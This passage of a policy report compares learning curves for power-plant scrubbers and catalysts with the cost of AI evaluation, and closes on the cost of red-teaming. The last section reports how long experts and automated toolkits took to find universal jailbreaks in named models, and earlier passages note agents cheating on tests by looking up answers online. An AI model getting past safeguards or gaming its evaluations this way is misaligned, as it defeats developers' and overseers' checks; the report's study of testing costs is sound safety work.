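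Rubin and colleagues corrected the estimates for inflation and small differences in design, and compared them with the total scrubber capacity installed worldwide. This gave them a like-for-like cost, which AI testing mostly lacks. They applied the same method to nitrogen-oxide catalysts, and Yeh, Rubin and colleagues later updated those figures in *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*. The table gives the learning rates, and one that Taylor and colleagues report from the records of working plants.

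| Technology and source | Capital cost | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers, standard design (Rubin and colleagues) | 11% | about 22% |
| Scrubbers, 88 working plants (Taylor and colleagues) | not estimated | 17% |
| Nitrogen-oxide catalysts (Rubin and colleagues) | 12% | 28% at most |
| Nitrogen-oxide catalysts, later estimate (Yeh and colleagues) | 14% | 42% |

The capital-cost figures are more reliable, because Rubin and colleagues could check them against plants that companies had built. A learning rate of 11% is respectable but slow. Capacity must double about six times to halve the cost, compared with about three times at solar's 20%. The median rate in the energy studies that Rubin and colleagues cite is 16%. They expect the decline in cost to level off after 30 or 40 years. Like other learning curves, these do not separate the effect of experience from the effects of research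 and competition, which they think also contributed.

Most of the operating-cost figures come from engineers' forecasts for plants that had not yet run. The catalyst figures are especially doubtful. Early studies assumed that a catalyst would last one year, the most that manufacturers would guarantee, and later studies assumed several years. Part of the apparent learning therefore came from correcting pessimistic forecasts, which is why Rubin and colleagues treat 28% as an upper bound. The later figure of 42% rests on the same kind of forecast and is no more reliable. There was real progress too. The inflation-adjusted price of catalysts in the United States fell from $830 to $220 per cubic foot between 1987 and 2000, with no matching fall in the price of the metals in them.

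The 17% figure for scrubbers is better evidence of learning by doing, because it comes from plants that operated continuously for at least twelve years. Early scrubbers corroded and clogged, sometimes so badly that workers had to stop them after a few days and clear the blockage with jackhammers or dynamite. In the late 1970s, boiler workers under a mechanical engineer typically ran the scrubbers. During the 1980s, power companies hired chemical engineers or trained specialist operators, and costs fell as they came to understand the chemistry.

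Wilson and colleagues' comparison of energy technologies, by contrast, gave scrubbers a negative learning rate, meaning that costs rose as more were installed. One possible reason is that later buyers had more difficult sites or stricter limits, which the standard-plant method holds constant. If so, both results could be right, because the cost of doing the same job could fall while the cost of meeting the law's requirements rose. The same could happen with AI testing.

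### Regulation, research money and patents

Taylor and colleagues used patents to examine what had prompted invention. Before the late 1960s, American inventors and companies took out no more than four patents a year on sulphur control, despite more than a decade of public research funding. After national standards arrived in 1970, the number never fell below 76 a year. The number of American scrubber suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

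They then compared annual patent counts with the dates of new or expected rules. In a carefully selected set of 1,237 patents, the rules accounted for 64% of the yearly variation. In a broader and less precise set, they accounted for 39%, and public research spending for only 4%. Expected laws mattered as well as enacted ones. Patents peaked in 1988, when the Senate was trying to pass an acid-rain law, and the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed attributed the peak to that attempt.

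This is weaker evidence against research funding than it looks. Taylor and colleagues had to decide how long inventors kept responding to each rule, and that freedom makes a good fit easier to get. Patents also leave out much of what public research produces. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power station in Kentucky, which Taylor and colleagues call key to the technology now used worldwide. The agency also ran a conference where operators, suppliers and researchers exchanged practical knowledge. Regulation led to some of this spending, because the EPA needed to show the courts that the equipment it was relying on worked.

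Nitrogen-oxide catalysts give a cleaner comparison, because countries adopted strict rules at different times. Relative to their overall patenting, Japanese inventors patented most in this field in the mid-to-late 1970s and German inventors in the mid-to-late 1980s, when their respective governments were imposing strict limits. American patenting showed no similar rise while American limits were weak. When the United States tightened its limits in the 1990s, its power companies could buy or license mature equipment from Japan and Germany. Yeh and colleagues do not claim that the rules caused the inventions, but a general rise in interest in clean air would not easily explain this pattern. The pattern also suggests that one country's mandate can lower costs for countries that regulate later.

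A rule can also end a line of research. The number of patents for cleaning coal before burning it grew quickly in the early 1970s. But the commercial methods removed less than 30% of the sulphur, so they could not meet the 1979 standard, and patenting collapsed. In the 1980s, suppliers developed cheaper, less thorough scrubbers for an acid-rain law they expected, but lost that market when the 1990 law let plants switch to lower-sulphur coal instead.

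### What the inventions improved

Patent counts do not measure whether the inventions made the air cleaner, so Popp tested this with annual survey data from American power plants for 1985 to 1997. The data covered 180 scrubbers and included the share of sulphur dioxide each removed, its running costs and the rules in force when the plant installed it. Popp combined the survey data with American patents on sulphur control granted since 1900.

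An invention takes time to spread and eventually becomes obsolete, so Popp built a "stock of knowledge" in which a patent's weight rises and then falls. In the main version, a patent granted s years ago has the weight

e^(−0.1s) · (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1)))

The first factor represents obsolescence and the second the spread of knowledge. The weight peaks after four years. Popp calculated one stock from all patents and another from those granted since 1990. Because rules influence both patents and purchases, Popp first predicted each stock from policies, prices and a time trend. Popp then tested whether scrubbers installed when the predicted stock was larger removed more sulphur or cost less to run, controlling for other influences such as the price of low-sulphur coal.

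A year's worth of patents granted before 1990, about 70, added only 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points to the share of sulphur dioxide that a new scrubber removed. A year's worth from the permit-trading period added about 1.6 points.

The older patents did save money. Four years after it was granted, the average one cut the cost of running a scrubber by about $4,100 a year, out of an average of about $3 million. Popp estimates that each patent saved the industry about $6 million over the life of the equipment, while American companies typically spent roughly $1.5 million on research per patent. Patents from the 1990s each saved about $6,400 a year, although the size of their advantage over the older ones depends on how quickly we assume knowledge becomes obsolete.

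The incentives explain both results. A plant under the 90% rule gained nothing by removing 97%, but every dollar it saved on running the scrubber was profit. Of the scrubbers installed under that rule, 44% removed exactly 90%, and only 17% removed more. Under permit trading, extra removal was worth money. Suppose a plant's coal would release 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber. Raising removal from 90% to 97% would cut its emissions from 5,000 tons to 1,500, leaving it 3,500 more permits to sell. At $100 a ton, about as low as prices went in the early years, those permits would earn $350,000 a year. Of the scrubbers installed in the 1990s outside the older federal standards, 73% removed at least 95%.

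Permit trading changed what scrubber inventions did, but it did not increase the amount of invention. The number of patents fell after 1990, probably in part because cheap low-sulphur coal and cheap permits reduced the demand for scrubbers.

Popp's finding for the 1990s is less secure than the one for the earlier period because it depends on only 26 scrubbers. The stock of post-1990 patents also starts at zero and grows, so its apparent effect could reflect anything else that was improving new scrubbers during those years. One possibility is the EPA's 1987 guidance, which told applicants for certain permits to start from the most stringent technology available and justify anything weaker.

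Taylor and colleagues also dispute that permit trading was better for innovation. They found that most of the improvement in cost and performance came before the 1990 law, and that the best scrubbers already removed 95% by 1989. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a plant under the 90% rule had no reason to pay for a 95% scrubber even if a supplier offered one. Permit trading may therefore have affected which scrubbers plants bought as much as it affected invention. To test whether useful older inventions had simply been waiting for buyers, Popp repeated the analysis assuming that patents had their greatest effect after 17 years. The older patents still made almost no difference to removal, which supports Popp's interpretation but doesn't settle the matter.

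### The ratchet effect

A fixed standard gives no reward for doing better than it requires. A standard that rises whenever technology improves may be worse, because it can punish improvement. If a power company finds a way to remove 97% of its sulphur and the regulator then demands 97% from everyone, the company has raised its own future costs. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which Popp raises in a footnote but does not test. The worry was reasonable under American law, which based standards for new plants on demonstrated technology and required the EPA to review those standards every four years.

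Taylor and colleagues nevertheless recommend standards that regulators revisit every five years or so and tighten as technology improves. They expect this to encourage continuous innovation. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who invents the technology. A power company loses when its discovery leads to a stricter rule, but an independent supplier gains because the rule requires its customers to buy the better product.

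*Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case among manufacturers of circulator pumps, which move water around heating systems. Companies that had developed efficient pumps promoted a voluntary energy label. Competitors then invested in research to catch up, and the regulation that followed led to further improvements. In AI, the ratchet effect would be more dangerous where developers design their own tests than where independent evaluators sell them, because a developer that invents a more revealing test may have to pass it for every later model.

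### Results that point the other way

However, *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology* (Bellas, 1998) examined the design, performance and cost of scrubbers at American coal plants and found no significant advance in the technology. The cost of running a particular scrubber did tend to fall as it aged, so operators seem to have learned, but a company buying a new scrubber may not have benefited. A similar result would be disappointing for AI policy, since a mandate is supposed to make testing cheaper for developers who have not yet bought any.

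Popp notes that Bellas's data included few scrubbers installed after the 1990 law, and that Bellas used the passage of time to measure technical change even though inventive activity had risen and fallen. These points weaken the null result but don't refute it. *Technological change for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under market-based regulation* later found that scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones, but costs seemed to drop once rather than keep falling. Competition from low-sulphur coal could cause such a drop without any learning, for example by forcing suppliers to cut their margins.

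The wider literature is more favourable. Grubb and colleagues reviewed more than 200 studies of energy and related technologies and concluded that higher demand, whether from energy prices, carbon prices or targeted policies, increased patenting in all but a few cases. Costs fell with cumulative investment for almost every technology, and several kinds of evidence suggest that deployment was the main cause. Popp and Rubin both co-wrote the review, so it is not entirely independent of the scrubber research.

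The evidence is thinnest on the question that matters most for a mandate, which is whether policy improves a technology or lowers its cost. Most studies link either policies to patents or deployment to costs, and few link policies all the way to costs. Grubb and colleagues found 27 quantitative studies of how energy and carbon prices affect patents, but only three of how they affect a technology's cost or performance. Regulation has been studied less than prices, with mixed results. In one study of seven European countries, a 10% increase in the strictness of insulation rules led to 3% more patents on energy efficiency, while a study of 21 countries found no significant effect from standards for buildings and appliances. The case studies all report that regulation led to innovation, but Grubb and colleagues warn that researchers may prefer to study regulations that seem to have worked.

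The review also found that quotas that let electricity companies choose among renewable sources mostly encouraged small improvements to mature technologies, while guaranteed prices for a particular source, such as solar power, did more for newer ones. A general duty to do some form of safety testing would probably work like the quotas, since most developers would choose whatever acceptable test was already cheapest.

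### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Scrubbers show that legal demand can bring in suppliers and lower the cost of equipment that hardly anyone would otherwise buy, but that the law may still be needed after the cost falls. Rubin and colleagues found no significant demand for the equipment without government action, even after decades of improvement. Under permit trading, Frey (2008) found that plants were likely to install scrubbers if they faced strict state rules and expected installation to be cheap. If the most important AI tests resemble scrubbers, a mandate might make them cheaper without creating a voluntary market. The savings would still be useful, because a government can more easily tighten a rule that costs little to obey.

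Popp's study suggests that if the law named a set of tests and a passing score, suppliers would compete to run those tests cheaply. They would have little reason to look for dangers that the tests missed, and developers might prefer that they did not.

The comparison with scrubbers fits evaluations imperfectly, because a scrubber removes pollution and an evaluation only detects problems. An evaluation is more like the instrument that measures the gas leaving a power station's chimney, so making it cheaper does not by itself make a model safer. Red-teaming is closer to a scrubber when the developer fixes the weaknesses that testers find.

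Both American approaches also relied on measurement. Engineers know how much sulphur enters the boiler in the coal and can measure how much leaves the chimney, so a regulator can require 90% removal or charge for every ton that remains. Nobody knows how many dangerous behaviours an AI model has, so nobody can show that a red team has found 90% of them. A government can still copy the 1979 rule by requiring a specified test, but it would struggle to reward better performance as the American system did after 1990.

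Finally, the chemistry of scrubbing stays the same, whereas AI tests go out of date as the models change. Limestone reacts with sulphur dioxide in the same way at every plant, so power companies could apply what they learned in 1975 to the scrubbers they built in 1985. A scrubber that removed 90% of the sulphur in 1980 would remove about as much from the same coal today.

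## What it costs to evaluate an AI model, and which way the cost is moving

The scrubber studies estimated costs for the same hypothetical power plant over two decades. Nobody has kept a comparable record for AI evaluations, but evaluators do publish prices, and some parts of an evaluation are getting much cheaper while others are getting much more expensive.

### What the money pays for

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model takes at least one to two weeks. METR estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work from step to step, and try it on a small practice set. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000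 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but the computer systems break down and some tasks need repair. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers examine them.

By then METR has already paid for the tasks and the human baselines, which record how long people need for each task. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and this can cost far more than the computing. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems with an eight-hour limit, METR used 71 attempts by experts. In a later experiment, METR assumed that an engineer's time costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. At that rate, 71 attempts of eight hours would cost about $85,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates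 that an AI agent needs $140 to $840 of computing for one pass through the same problems.

Evaluators can reuse test software, and they can also reuse tasks and human baselines until the tasks become too easy for models or the answers leak. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) could take a person-week before they built shared software that cut the time to hours. They also had to fix several scaffolds after OpenAI changed the interface to its models.

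Evaluators pay for inference, the computing a model uses as it works, every time they test a new model, and repeated runs multiply this cost. Each new model also produces new transcripts to review. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, the software behind Steinhardt's claim of a learning curve, to read the transcripts from four of their nine benchmarks. They found agents looking up the answers online, and a leak of test data that invalidated results they had already paid for.

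Some tests also need elaborate grading. PaperBench tests whether an agent can replicate 20 research papers and grades the results against 8,316 criteria. An AI grader costs $66 per paper with a small model and about $830 with a larger one, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The hardest item to price is expert judgement, such as deciding whether a failure shows a weak model or a badly chosen scaffold. Experts get better at this with practice, but their employer loses the skill if they change jobs.

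### Current prices

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. That is less than $2 a run for computing, excluding the researchers' time. The table shows how widely prices vary between tests. The first three figures come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) and the next two from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which gives June 2026 prices for three frontier models. The last two come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

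| Test | Tasks | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | median $22, highest $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repairs) | 50 | median $163, highest $1,600 |
| GAIA (research with web search) | 165 | median $140, highest $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | $715 to $935 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software repairs with images) | 517 | $641 to $2,270 |
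| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | 20 | about $9,500 |

Most of these prices cover one attempt at each task, which is often too few. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that repeating every combination of model and benchmark eight times would raise Kapoor and colleagues' bill from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. It cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Repeats also matter in tests for dangerous abilities, because one success may be enough to do harm. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt, a single run will miss the ability 95% of the time, and eight runs will still miss it 66% of the time.

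The same article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even $320,000 is less than 1% of that. Computing costs are therefore unlikely to stop a leading developer from running these tests. They are a more serious barrier for universities, journalists and small auditors, who might otherwise check the developer's results.

Better-designed scaffolds could also save a lot of money without any learning curve. The article describes a $22,000 experiment in which the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. But a safety evaluator cannot simply choose the cheapest, because a weak scaffold may lead them to underestimate what the model can do.

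### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

A static test scores a model's answers to a set of questions, which usually overlap so much that a few can stand in for the rest. Researchers cut one knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Others cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of static tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

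Item response theory, a statistical method from the design of school and university exams, explains why this works. In its simplest version, if a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the information that its answer gives about its ability is

p(1 − p)

A question's information value is 0.25 when p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An evaluator therefore learns about a twenty-fifth as much from a question the model is almost certain to get right as from one it is equally likely to get right or wrong. Evaluators can drop the thousands of questions in large static tests that add little information.

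Agent tests have fewer tasks to drop, usually dozens or hundreds in total, and each task takes a long run with an uncertain outcome. Performance also depends on the scaffold, so a subset of tasks that represents the whole test for one scaffold may not for another. Ndzomga tried keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, or a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the range as a factor of 2 to 3.5. It finds no general way to shorten tests in which the agent has to train a model, because the training is what these tests measure.

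With the best methods of selecting tasks, Ndzomga's shortened tests put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even for agents with scaffolds that weren't used to choose the tasks. The tests predicted the agents' actual scores much less reliably. Accurate rankings are enough for a leaderboard, but most safety decisions need accurate scores because they depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The filter also discards every task that no earlier agent could do, and those are the tasks most likely to reveal a new danger.

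Several methods published in 2026 try to do better. Shi and colleagues stop a run as soon as its outcome becomes predictable. In one example, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent another 22 steps testing the repair. Their predictor, trained on more than 21,000 earlier runs with known outcomes, was 89% to 97% accurate. Stopping early saved 13% to 26% of the steps and up to 44% of the tokens agents read, and it changed agents' scores by one or two percentage points on average.

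An evaluator can combine this method with a shorter list of tasks. Halving the number of tasks and saving 26% of the steps on the rest would leave 37% of the original steps. The real saving might be smaller, because the tasks worth keeping are the ones whose outcomes are hard to predict.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent at Meta whose developers test it repeatedly as they change it. A full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The paper uses 574 past runs to compare ways of estimating the full score from fewer questions. The best method chose each question based on the answers so far. With 200 questions, it came within about one percentage point of the full score on average, compared with 1.8 points for 200 questions chosen at random. Meta adopted a simpler method, a fixed set of questions covering the range of difficulty.

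Some evaluators want to find failures rather than estimate a score. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) had AI models judge how difficult each task in a software test looked, then ran an agent on the hardest-looking fifth. The agent failed 92% of those tasks, compared with 65% of a random fifth, so choosing tasks this way found about 42% more failures for the same spending. However, the failure rate on such a selection is a poor estimate of how often the agent fails in general.

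Many of these methods use records of past evaluations to make the next one cheaper, which is a form of learning from experience. A mandate that produced many evaluations could therefore lower costs, provided that evaluators shared their records. At present they mostly publish a single score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that if every expensive result served two users instead of one, it would save more than all the compression methods combined.

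But the records go out of date. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening tests and found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. A selection based on older models may work poorly for newer, more capable ones, and after a large jump in ability, random sampling can do about as well. She and Lin's results are encouraging partly because they tested successive versions of one agent. Past records help least with models that differ sharply from their predecessors, which are the models a regulator worries about most.

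### One test suite, two price trends

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the cheapest price available at the time, then estimated how that cost changed from year to year among models with the same score. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

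The estimates are imprecise. The estimated yearly fall was 5.3-fold on a set of difficult science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). It was 4.7-fold on the software benchmark, but that figure comes from only 13 observations, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This trend also rests on few observations, because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record. The two trends are compatible because newer models are often larger and reason at greater length, so they can use far more computing even as each unit of it gets cheaper. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, so the best performance costs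 ten times as much as before.

An evaluator has to test the model that a developer is about to release, and cannot substitute a cheaper one with last year's abilities. Falling prices therefore help most when the evaluator uses AI as a tool, for example to grade answers or read transcripts, because the evaluator can switch to the cheapest model that does the job well enough.

The same test suite can become cheaper to run on models of a given capability while becoming more expensive to run on the newest models. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks and an evaluator runs each one six times. If each run on today's best model costs $10, the computing costs $6,000. Reviewers and other staff cost another $30,000 per evaluation, regardless of how much computing the model uses. The table uses the slower end of both trends, with computing costs falling fivefold a year for a model as capable as today's best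 and rising threefold a year for the newest model.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, model as capable as today's best | $6,000 | $1,200 | $240 |
| Computing, newest model | $6,000 | $18,000 | $54,000 |
| Total with staff, model as capable as today's best | $36,000 | $31,200 | $30,240 |
| Total with staff, newest model | $36,000 | $48,000 | $84,000 |

The like-for-like cost of computing falls by 96% in two years, but the total falls by only 16%, because staff account for most of it. The bill for the newest model more than doubles. Even $84,000 may not buy an adequate test, since by then the newest model may solve most of the tasks easily. If the evaluator had to write 50 harder tasks at $5,000 each, including human baselines, that would add $250,000 before the first run. This works out to $25,000 per evaluation if the new tasks are used in ten evaluations,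 or $125,000 if they are used in only two.

The rise in computing costs would be hard to offset through an ordinary learning curve. At solar's learning rate of 20%, offsetting a threefold rise takes about five doublings of cumulative production, which would have to grow about 30-fold every year. Experience could still lower the costs of staff and task writing, which are larger than computing costs at first in this example.

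### How much computing is enough

In the example, the evaluator ran the newest model for as long as the test required. In practice, the evaluator has to decide when to stop the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that this decision can greatly change the result. The study tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It allowed many more tokens than usual, let the models submit repeated answers, and ran every task five times in each version of the experiment.

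The extra computing made a large difference on some tests and almost none on others. Raising the limit on a set of very hard mathematics problems from 1 million tokens to 10 million increased the average score by about 12 percentage points, although the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on a broad set of expert questions also rose by about 12 points. Nearly doubling an already generous limit on a software benchmark added only 0.3 points, as did raising the limit on a medical benchmark to about 600 times the usual one.

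To make a test adequate, evaluators therefore have to find out where more spending still changes the result, rather than just spend more on all of it. Finding this out requires some expensive runs. The problem also seems to grow with each generation of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks, and solved them more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens for tasks older models could already do.

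The effect on cyberattack tests matters most for safety. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a leading model can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The upward trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A government that relied on the cheaper test would underestimate both the danger and how quickly it was growing.

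AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens at around $10, and the highest at less than $60. But evaluators need many runs, and five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at the average price. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Success rates in that study rose by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubled. If S is the success rate and T the number of tokens allowed, this means

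S = a + b · log₂T

where a and b are constants for a particular model and set of tasks. Each increase of b in the success rate costs twice as much computing as the one before. If doubling the limit adds three percentage points, for example, adding fifteen takes 32 times as many tokens. Irregular, a company that took part in the research, suggests choosing the limit at which the average cost of a success is lowest. This suits someone asking whether an attack would be worth the money. It could stop too early for someone trying to find the most that a model can do, because late successes are often expensive.

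Longer tasks also need more computing. AISI found that an agent typically uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes weeks. If 50 million tokens cost $60, a billion cost $1,200, and five attempts at each of 100 tasks of that size would cost $600,000. The price of tokens may fall before evaluators need such tests routinely, but some already spend heavily on single tasks. The Decoder reports that METR allowed each of six models up to $10,000 to try to speed up the training of a small language model.

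Researchers disagree about how far extra computing keeps helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance plateaued with longer runs across ten leading models. Kapoor and colleagues found that asking models to reason harder lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. More recently, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on all four of its benchmarks, although the gains eventually shrank. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau. The results probably depend largely on whether an agent can check its own work, as it can when it runs a program or tries an attack.

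AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets", the amount of computing beyond which giving a model more reveals no new abilities. This would give a practical definition of the computing cost of adequate testing, but it would not help when the tasks are too easy. AISI reports that two recent models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests, which take a person up to 12 hours, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In early 2026, METR (2026) reported that a set of tasks it had just expanded was already almost too easy for models.

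The replacements will cost more. Three human attempts at each of 50 one-hour tasks would cost $22,500 at $150 an hour, and the same number of attempts at 20-hour tasks would cost $450,000. Evaluators can save money by asking experts to estimate the times, as METR does for some tasks, but the results are less certain.

### The missing learning curve

None of these figures is a learning curve. Gundlach and colleagues' price series is the most systematic, but it tracks the price by date rather than by the number of evaluations performed. They attribute the falling price to better algorithms, cheaper hardware and stronger competition among companies that sell access to models. Better algorithms alone lower the price by a factor of about three a year. Evaluators benefit from all three without having caused them, which is the situation Nordhaus warned about.

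Other comparisons over time are even less reliable. At September 2025 prices, the most expensive agent in Kapoor and colleagues' software test cost $32 per task. By June 2026, a newer model from the same developer cost about $1.43 per task on the full version of the test. That is more than 95% lower after nine months, but the models, scaffolds and selection of tasks were all different. The fall is only 56% when measured from the median agent in the earlier test, which cost $3.26 per task.

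METR has tested models for years, but its spending is a poor guide to evaluation costs. It runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so the total partly reflects how cautious the staff were. The philosopher Toby Ord learned this when he asked METR for cost data. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* instead uses a METR chart and finds moderate evidence that the newest agents cost more for each hour of human work they can replace. The chart covers few models, some of the prices are estimates, and it does not show whether METR's own work became more efficient.

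Measuring a real learning curve would require a product of constant quality, like the standard plant in the scrubber studies. Evaluators might agree on a standard job: 100 tasks of stated difficulty with six runs each, enough computing power for scores to level off, and a review of every suspicious transcript. They would also need to check that the review stayed equally thorough, perhaps by planting known faults in a sample of transcripts and recording how many the reviewers found.

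Evaluators could report two prices each year. The price of testing an unchanged older model would give the like-for-like cost, and the price of testing the newest model, including any new tasks, would give the cost of adequate testing. METR (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, between the spending needed to reach a fixed score and the score an agent reaches when spending is very high. METR adds that the second measure has no clear meaning if the score never levels off, and the cost of adequate testing would have the same problem.

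The record would also need cumulative volume, with separate counts for automated tests and expert evaluations. Meta's work on a single agent generates tens of thousands of evaluation runs, while METR may spend weeks on one model, so a combined total would reveal little about experience with difficult tests. Researchers would need figures for each evaluator as well as the industry to find out whether one evaluator's experience lowers another's costs.

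Finally, evaluators would have to record labour separately from computing. Suppose an evaluator's cost falls from $100,000 to $60,000 while cumulative volume doubles. The apparent learning rate is 40%, twice that of solar panels. But if the whole saving came from a fall in the price of computing, from $50,000 to $10,000, the staff became no more efficient and the true learning rate is zero. Ling and colleagues recommend separately reporting the number of test items, calls to the model, human reviews, calls to AI graders and elapsed time. Adding the hours spent writing tasks and the hours spent on human baselines would cover most of what an evaluator pays for.

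Researchers would also need a sudden change in demand like the wartime one, such as a mandate that took effect in one country before others, to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Evaluators would have to start recording their hours some time before the mandate took effect, because the hours would be difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

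## The cost of red-teaming and of interpretability tools

A red team either finds a weakness or gives up, so testers can use the work per discovery as a unit of cost. Interpretability has no such unit, because researchers disagree about what would show that they have understood a model. This makes its costs harder to compare and the work harder to buy.

### What it costs to find a weakness

Most published figures on the cost of red-teaming concern jailbreaks, techniques that make a model give help its developer has forbidden. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works on many different forbidden requests. The buyer pays for experts' hours, and for computing when software does some of the searching for jailbreaks. The developer's staff also spend time giving the testers access and fixing the problems they find.

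The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, because the weakness was already public. The later system took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, because they had to develop a new jailbreak. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for an engineer, the labour would have cost $25 for the earlier system and a little over $1,000 for the later one.

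Tests of cyberattack safeguards have given similar figures. The institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute then found several in GPT-5.6, often within hours.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on what the developer chose to protect. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences. It has found a universal jailbreak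 in every system it has tested.

Software can do some of this work at a known price. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI broke known attacks into components, built a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, then calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one. The table compares FAR.AI's results with the institute's.

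| System | Tester | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system, biology | UK AI Security Institute experts | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later, biology | UK AI Security Institute experts | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | UK AI Security Institute experts | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5, all subjects | FAR.AI software | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI software | under $300 |
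| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI software | none found, estimated at over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's test is the closest thing red-teaming has to a standard product, because anyone with the toolkit could repeat it on next year's models and compare the prices. Those prices measure how hard a system is to break with this toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker would do better. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

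### What automation adds

OpenAI used far more computing on GPT-5.6. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would have cost about $1 million. The best attack it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks, and OpenAI improved the safeguards until that attack no longer worked at all. Four private red-teaming firms also tested the system for more than a month.

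The UK AI Security Institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round of their testing. They had help that a real attacker would not have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback from its safeguards, so an outsider would need more hours than they did. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's cheap standard test and failed an expensive expert one in the same month. If a law accepted either test as "red-teaming", the developer could choose the cheap one.

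Software is taking over some red-teaming work from experts. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once experts have automated a method, others can run it for the cost of the computing. The experts then move on to attacks that the software cannot yet find, so their hours may not become cheaper.

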